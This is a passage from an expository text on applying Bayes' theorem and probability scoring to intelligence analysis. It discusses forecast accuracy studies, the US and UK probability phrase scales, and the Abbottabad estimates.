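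Weissman also multiplies the ratios for several items of evidence and concludes that a market origin is about 500 times less likely than the evidence would suggest for animal origins in general. One item is reports of the outbreak from before the market cases, and another is early patients with no link to the market. Each has a ratio of 10, but both could follow from a single fact, that the virus was already spreading elsewhere in the city. As with two reports of one mobilisation, multiplying their ratios overstates the case to the extent that the two items overlap.

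### Doubt about the model itself

Weissman observes that the odds in these public analyses vary widely, mostly because of a few enormous likelihood ratios. Such ratios tend to appear when analysts use a simple model of what each hypothesis predicts and ignore other versions of the hypothesis, unreliable data and the chance that the model is wrong.

An analyst can allow for the chance that a model is wrong in the same way as for an unreliable source. Suppose a model gives the market cluster a probability of 0.5 if the virus came from the market and 0.0005 if it came from a laboratory, a ratio of 1,000. The analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the cluster would have a probability of 0.1 either way. The likelihoods become 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.48 and 0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0055, and the ratio falls to about 88. Even a 1 per cent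 chance of a bad model would reduce it to about 330. In a network, the analyst would add a node for whether the model is sound and draw an arrow from it to every item that relies on the model, because a single error could affect them all.

Weissman treats the starting odds as uncertain too, by roughly a factor of ten either way, and averages the final probabilities over that range. For example, if two equally plausible starting points lead to odds of 110 to 1 and 11,000 to 1, the probabilities are 99.1 and 99.99 per cent, and their average corresponds to about 220 to 1. Averaging the odds directly would give more than 5,500 to 1, so the uncertainty would make the result more extreme. With a distribution that allows for occasional larger errors, Weissman's 1,100 to 1 becomes 85 to 1.

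This averaging accounts for errors in the starting odds, but not for missing evidence or a shared bias in the ratios. Finding those requires outside criticism, and Weissman credits the objections of Dustin Wehr, who prepared them with help from the language model Claude Opus 5.

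## How accurate analysts' probabilities are, and what improves them

To judge how accurate analysts' probabilities are, a researcher needs hundreds of them on questions whose outcomes are now known. Nobody can yet check the public odds on the origin of Covid-19, because nobody knows the answer, and the CIA's panels of the 1970s could check theirs only against wars that did not happen. Several large collections of forecasts with known outcomes now exist, and analysts look very accurate in some and inaccurate in others.

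### Scoring a forecast

If an analyst gives a coup a 30 per cent chance and the coup happens, the analyst may have judged badly or been unlucky. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. Someone who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, and someone who picks numbers at random scores about 0.33 on average.

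Suppose three analysts each make the same four forecasts.

| Event | Happened? | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed | Yes | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Election postponed | Yes | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Government falls | No | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Border closes | No | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Analyst A is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events that A called 50 per cent likely happened. But A's forecasts are useless, because they do not separate the events that happened from those that did not. Separating them is called discrimination, and B does it perfectly, since both events that B put at 60 per cent happened and neither of those at 40 did. B is still badly calibrated, because B is underconfident, and forecasts of 100 and 0 per cent would have matched the outcomes. C is just as badly calibrated but overconfident, since only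 half of the events that C called 90 per cent likely happened.

The score splits into parts that measure these two qualities:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and equals *b* × (1 − *b*) if a share *b* of the events happened. Here it is 0.25. To calculate the other two parts, the researcher groups forecasts with the same stated probability. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the share of events that happened in each group and the share that happened overall. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. A's score is 0.25 − 0 + 0, B's is 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.16, and C's is 0.25 − 0 + 0.16.

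### Six years of Canadian forecasts

The best evidence on working analysts comes from the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, whose Middle East and Africa division put numbers on its forecasts from 2005 to 2011. Analysts chose from nine values between 0 and 10 out of 10. The numbers stayed in internal drafts, and the finished reports used only words. According to David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, writing in Policy Options, the numbers served as reminders to analysts of what their words were supposed to mean. Alan Barnes had already begun tracking how the forecasts turned out when Mandel proposed a formal study.

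Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war in the next six months. The Brier score was 0.074, the same as if the analysts had always given the actual outcome a probability of 73 per cent. That score is 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for miscalibration. In 94 per cent of the forecasts, the analyst gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent.

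The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Like B in the example, they gave probabilities that were less extreme than their ability to tell events from non-events justified. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at telling events from non-events.

Mandel and Barnes then tried correcting the forecasts by raising their odds to the power of 2.2, which strengthens conclusions. The CIA's 1967 discount for doubtful reports also used a power, but applied it to likelihood ratios to weaken them. With the correction, odds of 3 to 1 become about 11 to 1, so 75 per cent turns into 92. This cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They had picked the power that worked best on these same forecasts, so it might do less well on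 new ones. A version using only the nine original values did nearly as well, but it turned 9 out of 10 into certainty, which is useless as a starting probability for a Bayesian calculation.

The researchers left out the 16 per cent or so of forecasts that analysts had worded too vaguely to be given a numerical probability, and about a fifth of the rest, which had no clear outcome. Treating the vague forecasts as 50 per cent probabilities raised the Brier score only to 0.097, and giving partial marks for the unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090.

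A more serious worry is that the questions were easy. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined this with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of them by translating the analysts' words into numbers. The key judgments at the head of reports were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts within five percentage points of certainty, which should have been the easy ones, separated events from non-events less well than the others. These results are reassuring but indirect. A direct test would compare the analysts' accuracy with that of well-read outsiders answering the same questions.

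Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this work and again found high accuracy and underconfidence, whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers themselves. They reused data from the earlier studies, so their paper does not independently confirm those results. Their new finding was that much of the accuracy disappears if readers interpret the analysts' probability words in their own way.

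The Canadian studies show that expert judgment can be accurate without Bayes' theorem, which makes that judgment harder for the formula to beat. They do not test the theorem. Mandel and Barnes describe a process of drafting, consultation and review by a manager, in which no one multiplied likelihood ratios.

### American reports and a classified market

Measuring an agency's accuracy is much harder when it states its forecasts only in words. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports with the probabilities from a classified prediction market. Each report gave the agreed view of analysts from several agencies. Stastny and Lehner posted the forecasts as questions on the market, where analysts across the agencies bet points on the answers. Five experienced analysts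 then read the reports and estimated the probability each forecast implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to what happened than the reports' implied ones.

Mandel (2019) pointed out in a reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, that the readers had made their own forecasts before opening each report, and he scored those forecasts too.

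| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after reading | 0.150 |

The score in the third row is no better than answering 50 per cent to everything, but it only partly reflects the quality of the reports. It also depends on the readers, whose interpretations tracked their own opinions. The reader whose own forecasts were most accurate also found the most accurate forecasts in the reports, and ranking all five readers by each measure gave almost the same order. The score also depends on how well the reports' wording matched the market's questions. A report might warn of "widespread internal violence" while the market's question asked about 100 deaths in one week.

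The comparison does not show that the market benefited from the wisdom of crowds, since individual readers did as well as the market. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to ordinary analysts, some using the approved phrases and others using numbers.

### Officials answering a survey

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports the largest collection of judgments by officials, which is very different from the Canadian one. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries at four defence colleges and schools. They made 63,130 judgments, mostly about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

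Statements that the officials called 90 per cent likely to be true were true slightly less than 60 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. They had some knowledge, since they gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Their forecasts were, if anything, worse. Officials who answered in words did no better, and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

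Respondents also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever they were asked about. Friedman asked some people how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs of questions the average total was 110. An agency that asks only "Is Iraq building centrifuges?" will therefore tend to get too high a probability. Listing every hypothesis, as Bayes' theorem requires, partly guards against this, but it does not stop analysts from rating evidence more generously for the hypothesis they have in mind.

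Before the survey, a randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. This group scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The group still did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

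Differences in the tasks may explain why the Canadian analysts were underconfident and these officials were far too confident. The Canadians wrote about their own regions, had time, chose what to forecast and had to defend it to a manager. Friedman's officials worked alone and without research, answering 30 to 40 questions that somebody else had chosen. Friedman presents the survey as a measure of intuition rather than of finished analysis. A quiz that includes many surprising facts will also make anyone who relies on sensible assumptions look overconfident. Reversing the wording of questions, as Friedman did, removes the lean towards "yes" but doesn't fix this problem.

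### Agencies that do not keep score

An agency that does not score its forecasts can learn little about its own accuracy from these audits. The Canadian division had a record because someone there insisted on numerical probabilities and checked the outcomes, and a unit willing to do that may be unusually careful in other ways. Another unit could err in the opposite direction, toward overconfidence. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's review of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were very overconfident at first and improved over time. Mandel and Barnes advised other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the Canadian correction. An overconfident agency that raised its odds to the power of 2.2 would make its errors much worse.

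Mandel and Barnes give several reasons why agencies seldom check the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. Analysts rarely use numbers, nobody records the outcomes, psychologists have only recently explained how to score forecasts, and managers may fear the results.

Even a complete record covers only the forecasts that analysts made, so an attack that nobody thought to write about does not affect the score. Every forecast also counts equally, so a wrong forecast about a war affects the score no more than an equally wrong one about a cabinet reshuffle.

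### The forecasting tournaments

In 2011 IARPA began a series of tournaments to find out how well people could forecast world politics. It wrote the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before a certain date. Competing research teams recruited forecasters and looked for ways to combine their answers. The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, won. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, which 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions.

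The project assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams, and gave a random subset an hour of training on topics such as base rates, common biases and how to extend a trend. Untrained people working alone scored 0.189 on average, and trained people in teams scored 0.136. At the end of each year the project picked out its top 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters. They averaged 0.093 and generally went on beating the others in later years, so their results were not just luck. These scores can't be compared with the Canadian 0.074, because the questions were different.

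The project's winning method combined many people's forecasts, gave more weight to those with good records, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 100 percent. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) describes averaging the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to averaging in decibans, the unit used at Bletchley Park.

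Bayes' theorem explains why the last step can help. Suppose three analysts start from even odds and each holds one independent item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each correctly estimates 75 per cent, so their average is also 75 per cent. But someone who had all three items would multiply the ratios and get odds of 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. If all three analysts had instead read the same report, 75 per cent would be right and moving it closer to certainty would be a mistake. How far to move the average therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and analysts in one agency, reading the same cables, probably share more than volunteers scattered across the internet.

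Friedman and colleagues describe superforecasters as flexible, drawing on many kinds of information without following any one method. It is therefore unlikely that many of them routinely wrote out the likelihoods used in Bayes' theorem. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, a summary of a book on the project, says good forecasters updated a lot, but not too much.

Under Bayes' theorem, a steady supply of weak evidence should produce frequent small revisions. At even odds, an item with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should move a forecast from 50 to about 55 per cent. But people who revise too little also move in small steps, so the evidence that forecasters reason correctly is their accuracy, not the pattern of their revisions. The project randomised training and teamwork but not the use of likelihood ratios, so its results don't show whether writing out the calculation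 would have helped.

### What rounding costs

An analyst who multiplies likelihood ratios ends up with a figure like 12 per cent, and sceptics call such precision false. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman and colleagues tested whether such precision makes forecasts more accurate. They rounded the tournament forecasts to the middle of wider bands, as if the forecasters had used a limited set of phrases, and calculated how much the Brier scores got worse.

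| Bands | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases, current US standard | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Three, like "low", "moderate" and "high" | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Two, "likely" or "unlikely" | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |

The losses were consistent across regions, topics and the time left before a question closed. Coarse language clearly loses information, but the loss from the current standard is tiny for most people. The huge percentage losses for superforecasters arise partly because they had so little error to begin with. Someone who gives 98 per cent to an event that happens has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 83 per cent multiplies that error by about 70, but adds only 0.027 to the score.

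The calculation also assumes that readers take each phrase to mean the exact middle of its band. It therefore measures only the accuracy lost by using broad bands, and leaves out any further loss from readers misunderstanding the phrases.

Friedman and colleagues also asked how many bands each person's record could justify. For superforecasters the average was about 11. For an ordinary male forecaster of average skill, one of their regressions implies fewer than four, partly because someone who has made few forecasts cannot show a reliable difference between narrow bands. Once they had allowed for accuracy, training, teamwork and the number of questions answered predicted how many bands a record could justify, while education, mathematical skill and thinking style hardly did. The result for mathematical skill matters because Kent had divided analysts into "poets" and "mathematicians", as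 if only the second group could be expected to use numbers.

Rounding does more damage during a Bayesian calculation than at the end of one. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an offensive at 10 per cent but records only that it falls in the lowest of seven equal bands, whose midpoint is 7 per cent. A remark like the Israeli finance minister's, with a likelihood ratio of 1.24, raises 7 per cent to just under 9. That is still in the lowest band, so the recorded estimate returns to 7. After ten such independent remarks, the estimate would still be 7 per cent, whereas the unrounded calculation would have reached 48 per cent. An agency that reports probabilities in phrases should at least keep the underlying numbers.

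### Teaching analysts the arithmetic

Intelligence agencies train their analysts to beware of bias, but Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that this training rests on respected insiders' common sense, which nobody has tested systematically. Better evidence supports teaching people to restate problems in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages.

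The finance minister's remark shows how this works. Imagine 1,000 months like this one. In 100 of them Israel is planning an offensive, and the minister makes the remark in 99 of those. In the other 900 it is not planning one, and the minister makes the remark in 720. So the remark occurs in 819 months, and Israel is planning an offensive in 99 of them, or 12 per cent. The calculation is the same as in Bayes' theorem, but people find it easier to see which cases to count.

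Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested this kind of instruction on 43 trainees at Canada's military intelligence school. They solved eight problems, took a short tutorial that showed the counts as a branching tree, and then solved eight matching problems. In each problem, a mystery person belonged to one of two equally large groups. In one, 42 per cent of Group A and 2 per cent of Group B had a certain trait, and the person had it. The correct probabilities are 95 per cent for Group A and 5 per cent for Group B. Someone who confuses the probability of having the trait given the group with the probability of being in the group given the trait will answer 42 and 2, which add up to 44 instead of 100.

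The trainees' two probabilities added up to 91 per cent on average before the tutorial and 99 per cent after it. On problems where confusing the two probabilities would have made the total too low, it rose from 83 to 95 per cent. Among trainees other than the three who had mostly answered 50–50 at first, the share whose answers added up correctly on all eight problems rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The trainees who had started worst improved most. When trainees were asked to name the person's group, the share who always chose the group they had rated more probable rose from 53 to 83 per cent.

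Mandel had no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for some of the gain. He tested the trainees only immediately after training, so he cannot say whether the gain lasted. In earlier experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer, whose participants were not intelligence analysts, people who learned to use frequencies were still doing as well after five weeks, and in one case three months, while those who had learned the formula forgot much of it.

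The problems were also far simpler than an analyst's. Both groups were the same size, so trainees could ignore the starting odds and still answer correctly. Each problem had only one item of evidence and supplied the likelihoods. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) showed that frequencies also help when there are several items of evidence or more than two hypotheses. Experience may reduce the benefit. The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* mentions that business students gained more from frequencies than experienced managers did.

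Mandel's tutorial improved the coherence of probability estimates, but estimates can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. No version of the training helps an analyst decide whether a minister's remark has a likelihood of 0.80 or 0.70. Some Canadian intelligence courses adopted the tutorial, but Mandel thought Bayes' theorem itself was of limited use to analysts as long as so few of their assessments rested on numerical evidence.

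### Can political events have probabilities at all?

Analysts' probabilities carry information even about events that happen only once. The Canadian analysts forecast hundreds of different one-off events, and those they called likely happened far more often than those they called unlikely, though this does not make any single figure right. This result is a better answer than theory to the oldest objection to this work, which is that a war or a revolution happens once, so there is no frequency for a probability to match. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite the theoretical reply that every event is unique in some respects, and that whether it has a frequency depends on which other events one groups it with.

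Analysts at most agencies seldom find out how accurate their forecasts were, and critics also say this prevents them from learning to judge probabilities. Yet the Canadian analysts discriminated well without systematic feedback. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend forecasts to sceptical managers and readers kept the analysts careful but also made them underconfident, though they had no comparison group to test this. Feedback might have corrected the underconfidence.

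The tournaments provide weaker evidence about questions with long horizons or vague outcomes. IARPA chose its questions for their relevance to policy, without regard to whether they suited statistical methods. But each question needed an outcome that a judge could determine, and forecasters made their predictions an average of only 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues found that precision was as valuable at longer intervals as at shorter ones within the tournaments' range, but say they cannot draw conclusions about forecasts several years ahead.

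None of the data establish how accurate forecasts are when the other side is trying to mislead the forecaster. No government had a reason to mislead the tournament's volunteers. The Canadian analysts wrote about governments with secrets to keep, but Mandel and Barnes sorted the analysts' forecasts by difficulty, importance, time frame and experience, not by whether anyone was trying to deceive them. Deception is most likely in strategic warning, the problem for which the CIA took up Bayes' theorem.

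Scoring is also least informative for rare events. Suppose war breaks out in one month out of 100. An agency that estimates a 1 per cent chance every month gets a Brier score of 0.0099 (lower is better), and one that estimates 5 per cent every month gets 0.0115. A third estimates 5 per cent in the quiet months and 60 per cent just before the war, and gets 0.0041. All three would score far better than the Canadian analysts, although only the third gave any warning.

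## Reporting probabilities to policymakers

An accurate probability helps a government only if the official reading it understands what the analyst meant. In March 1951 US intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording. One had meant 20 per cent, another 80, and the rest figures in between. In odds, the highest answer was 16 times the lowest, a larger difference than the tenfold shift produced by nine months of evidence in the CIA's replay of the Cuban missile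 crisis.

### Kent's scale

Kent and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to assign fixed meanings to words for probability. They first listed 11 phrases and attached a number to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels.

| Phrase | Chance of the event | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
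| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Sherman Kent's "Words of Estimative Probability" reserves "possible", with no adjective, for events whose odds nobody can estimate. An analyst using Bayes' theorem must give even these events a prior probability, because the calculation requires one.

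Kent treated "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain". By the same logic, the "highly unlikely" in the 1962 estimate on missiles in Cuba meant about 7 per cent. The CIA's replay started close to that, at 9 per cent in January 1962, but had reached 25 per cent by the time the agencies approved the estimate.

Some colleagues pasted Sherman Kent's chart, which matched words of probability to numerical odds, on their walls, and others laughed at it. His most serious opponents, whom he called "poets", thought that a writer on uncertain human affairs could convey only a general sense, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent admitted that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully he chose his words. He also saw that a reader may dismiss a grave event described as "improbable", even though a 30 per cent chance of it matters a great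 deal.

Kent gave up on printing the chart in every estimate and took to nagging his colleagues instead. When the CIA later reissued his essay, it said that his efforts to put numbers on judgments "did not prevail". Kent had also sponsored a survey of the people who wrote and read estimates. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

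### The request of 1975

In July 1975 a working group of the National Security Council's intelligence committee pressed for a paper on how to state uncertainty explicitly. Its members had heard briefings on probabilities in arms control and warning, but wanted guidance for "softer" subjects such as political judgments. The request went to Edward Proctor at the CIA, and Lew Lapham, director of the Office of Political Research, replied on 8 August.

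In the CIA memorandum *Stating Uncertainties in Intelligence Estimates* (1975), Lapham dismissed another review of past efforts as "a pretty sterile exercise" that would end up roughly where Kent had. He instead offered new techniques, including his office's Bayesian analyses and a method, still being tested, in which a group of experts would judge how various contingencies would change a situation. He argued that the vagueness starts when someone defines the question, so analysts have to frame the problem more carefully before they can state its uncertainties.

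The office's own Middle East reports support Lapham on this, because the analysts had to settle on four hypotheses before anyone could draw the reports' charts of average probabilities. But the officials had asked how analysts should express uncertainty to them, and Lapham answered mainly with ways of producing the figures. He had no evidence on what readers would do with the figures.

### What an Israeli minister did with the numbers

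Some evidence existed by then, but it was secret. In early 1975 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was trying to negotiate an agreement between Egypt and Israel. He had passed on the CIA's view that failure would have dire consequences for the region, and Israeli military intelligence broadly agreed. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical and wanted his own assessment. Zvi Lanir, who ran the ministry's new research centre, produced it with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes the episode.

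The pair defined five outcomes of the talks: one success and four failures, which differed in whom Washington would blame, if anyone. They also listed 22 events that might seriously worry a leader, such as all-out war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan. Each event had to be definite enough for a clairvoyant to say whether it would happen. Graduate students interviewed 19 analysts, academics and ministry officials for about three hours each, asking how probable each event was under the different outcomes.

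The report had fewer than 2,000 words. The judges thought the outcome of the talks made no difference to 12 of the events. For seven others, it mattered whether the talks failed but not why, and for three the reason mattered too. The main harm from failure was a higher probability of war.

When the ministry's director-general saw the figure for war with Syria, he said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Israel had lost more than 2,300 soldiers in the 1973 war, so raising the chance of another such war by 10 percentage points would mean about 230 more deaths on average. Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting", but he valued the way a few judgments had surprised him and made him think harder.

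The judges' probability estimates did not deserve much trust. They were implausibly close to 50 per cent, and when Lanir and Kahneman reexamined them decades later, they found a more serious fault. The judges said that failed talks would make war more probable, but not that they would make the fall of the Jordanian or Saudi regime more probable, although a war would surely have shaken both. Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the judges had answered an easier question, whether the failure of the talks would directly cause each event.

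They say this is certainly a mistake, though it may have been a small one. Suppose failure raised the chance of war from 10 to 20 per cent, and a regime had a 30 per cent chance of falling if there was a war and a 5 per cent chance if there was not. Its overall chance of falling would rise only from 7.5 to 10 per cent, a difference that a judge giving rough figures might ignore. The kind of error matters more than its size, because every likelihood in Bayes' theorem is also a conditional probability. Analysts who ask only whether an attack plan would directly cause a report will overlook indirect links between the two.

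Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis because the readers cared so little about the numbers, and Lanir lost much of his because the judges found conditional probabilities so hard. Both still liked the short format, which they compared to the dials in a cockpit, where a pilot mainly needs to notice what has changed. The two readers' reactions suggest that a figure without a comparison makes little impression, though two readers of a single report can't settle how officials use probabilities.

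### The American and British scales

Today's rules keep the words for probability and define them with numbers, much as Kent wanted. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, sets out the rules in the United States. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

| US phrase | US range | British phrase | British range |
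|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

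Later amendments to ICD 203 covered annual training and the official who handles complaints about bias, and the British government lists no update to its guidance since March 2025. Differences between the American and British scales matter to allies who share reports. A 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" in Washington but a "realistic possibility" in London. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges and no phrase for exactly even odds.

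Both scales are crudest for rare dangers. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) points out that readers cannot tell from the word "remote" whether the odds are one in a hundred or one in a million. If new evidence multiplied the odds of an attack by ten, from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 26, a British analyst would write "remote chance" both times.

Many analysts may not use the scales at all. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them followed the ICD 203 framework. The article proposes four ranges instead of seven and objects that analysts must now make five-point distinctions, though this is true only at the two ends of the scale, since "unlikely" and "likely" each span 25 points. Coarser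 ranges would reduce accuracy only slightly for most forecasters, as the tournament data showed, but a great deal for the best ones.

### The house in Abbottabad

In spring 2011 the CIA thought it might have found Osama bin Laden in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Officers had found the compound by following a man they thought was his former courier. In a phone call, the man had said he was back "with the same people as before". But the house could have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. At a meeting with President Obama, the CIA team leader put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 per cent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60, most people said about 80, and a "Red Team" whose job was to challenge the evidence said 40 or even 30. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were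 about 50–50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a probability range always implies a single figure. Suppose a decision-maker thinks 40 and 80 per cent are equally credible. This is like drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which, where 40 per cent of the marbles in one urn are red and 80 per cent in the other. The chance of drawing red is 60 per cent. If the higher estimate is twice as credible as the lower, the chance is 67 per cent.

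| Way of combining the advisers' figures | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 | 69% |
| Average of the same figures in decibans | 75% |
| Average without the Red Team's 40 | 78% |
| President's own conclusion | 50% |

Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the Red Team's estimate less weight because the team's instructions biased it downwards. Bayes' theorem supports this. If the team would have reported 40 per cent whether or not bin Laden was in the house, its figure has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the probability that he was there. The team's arguments may still be worth hearing.

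As with the tournament forecasts, averaging is right only if the advisers have counted the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both think there is a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but someone who knew both facts should go higher than either analyst. If the two items are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios are about 8 and 13, and together they raise the probability to 84 per cent.

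In 2011, the advisers seem to have had the same information. Morell said afterwards that they were "all looking at the same things" and that their estimates differed because of their past experience. His own experience included the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Pushing the average closer to certainty, as the tournament teams did, would therefore have been a mistake.

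People with the same evidence can disagree about the starting odds or about the weight of the evidence, and the president could not tell which from the team leader's final figure of 95 per cent and Morell's of 60. If both thought the evidence multiplied the odds by 30, the team leader must have started at about 39 per cent and Morell at about 5, and the president should have asked how many such leads had turned out to be right. If both instead started at 10 per cent, the team leader must have thought the evidence multiplied the odds by 171 and Morell by 13.5, and the president should have asked what else could explain the courier and the house.

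Obama's 50–50 estimate was lower than any of the averages. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that people adjust probabilities towards caution and fall back on 50 per cent when a question is complicated. Obama had good reason for caution because he knew, as Kay recounts in *The Point Of Probabilities*, that a similarly daring plan to rescue hostages in Tehran had ended in fiasco and may have denied Jimmy Carter a second term. But the consequences of failure should affect the decision about whether to act, not the estimate of whether bin Laden was at home.

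Obama ordered the raid at odds he considered even, so a higher figure would probably not have changed his decision. Bin Laden was there, but that favours the team leader's estimate of 95 per cent over one of 40 per cent by only 2.4 to 1, which is not enough to prove the team leader right.

### What a confidence rating adds

In a 2014 interview carried by WUSF, Friedman said the president should have received one weighted average and a separate statement of confidence. US and British analysts already attach such ratings to some judgments. Under ICD 203, confidence reflects the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of sources. The directive also says analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. British analysts choose high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex and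 changeable the subject is.

These definitions leave it unclear what confidence adds to the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) write in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence". A paper from the US National Intelligence University, finished in 2019 and released in 2024, found that years of revised guidance had not ended the confusion. Agencies disagreed about the criteria, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". Its main complaint was that the same factors determine both the probability and the confidence. It called it nonsensical to judge with low confidence that a country will "almost certainly" invade tomorrow.

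When an analyst applies Bayes' theorem, poor sources lower the likelihood ratios of their reports, so the stated probability already reflects doubt about the sources. A reader who lowers it again because of "low confidence" counts that doubt twice. Pairing a high probability with low confidence makes sense only if the probability comes mainly from the prior odds. For example, an analyst with no reports at all can safely say that two friendly countries will almost certainly not go to war tomorrow.

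Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that confidence should describe how far an estimate might move if the agency kept collecting intelligence for a set period, which the probability alone does not show. They call this responsiveness and illustrate it with three reports the president might have received in April 2011, each beginning with a 70 per cent chance that bin Laden is in the house.

| Prospects for new intelligence | What analysts might believe a month later |
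|---|---|
| Nothing more to collect | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely |
| Small changes | 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in 20) |
| Possible proof | 100% (35 chances in 100), 0% (15 in 100) or still 70% (50 in 100) |

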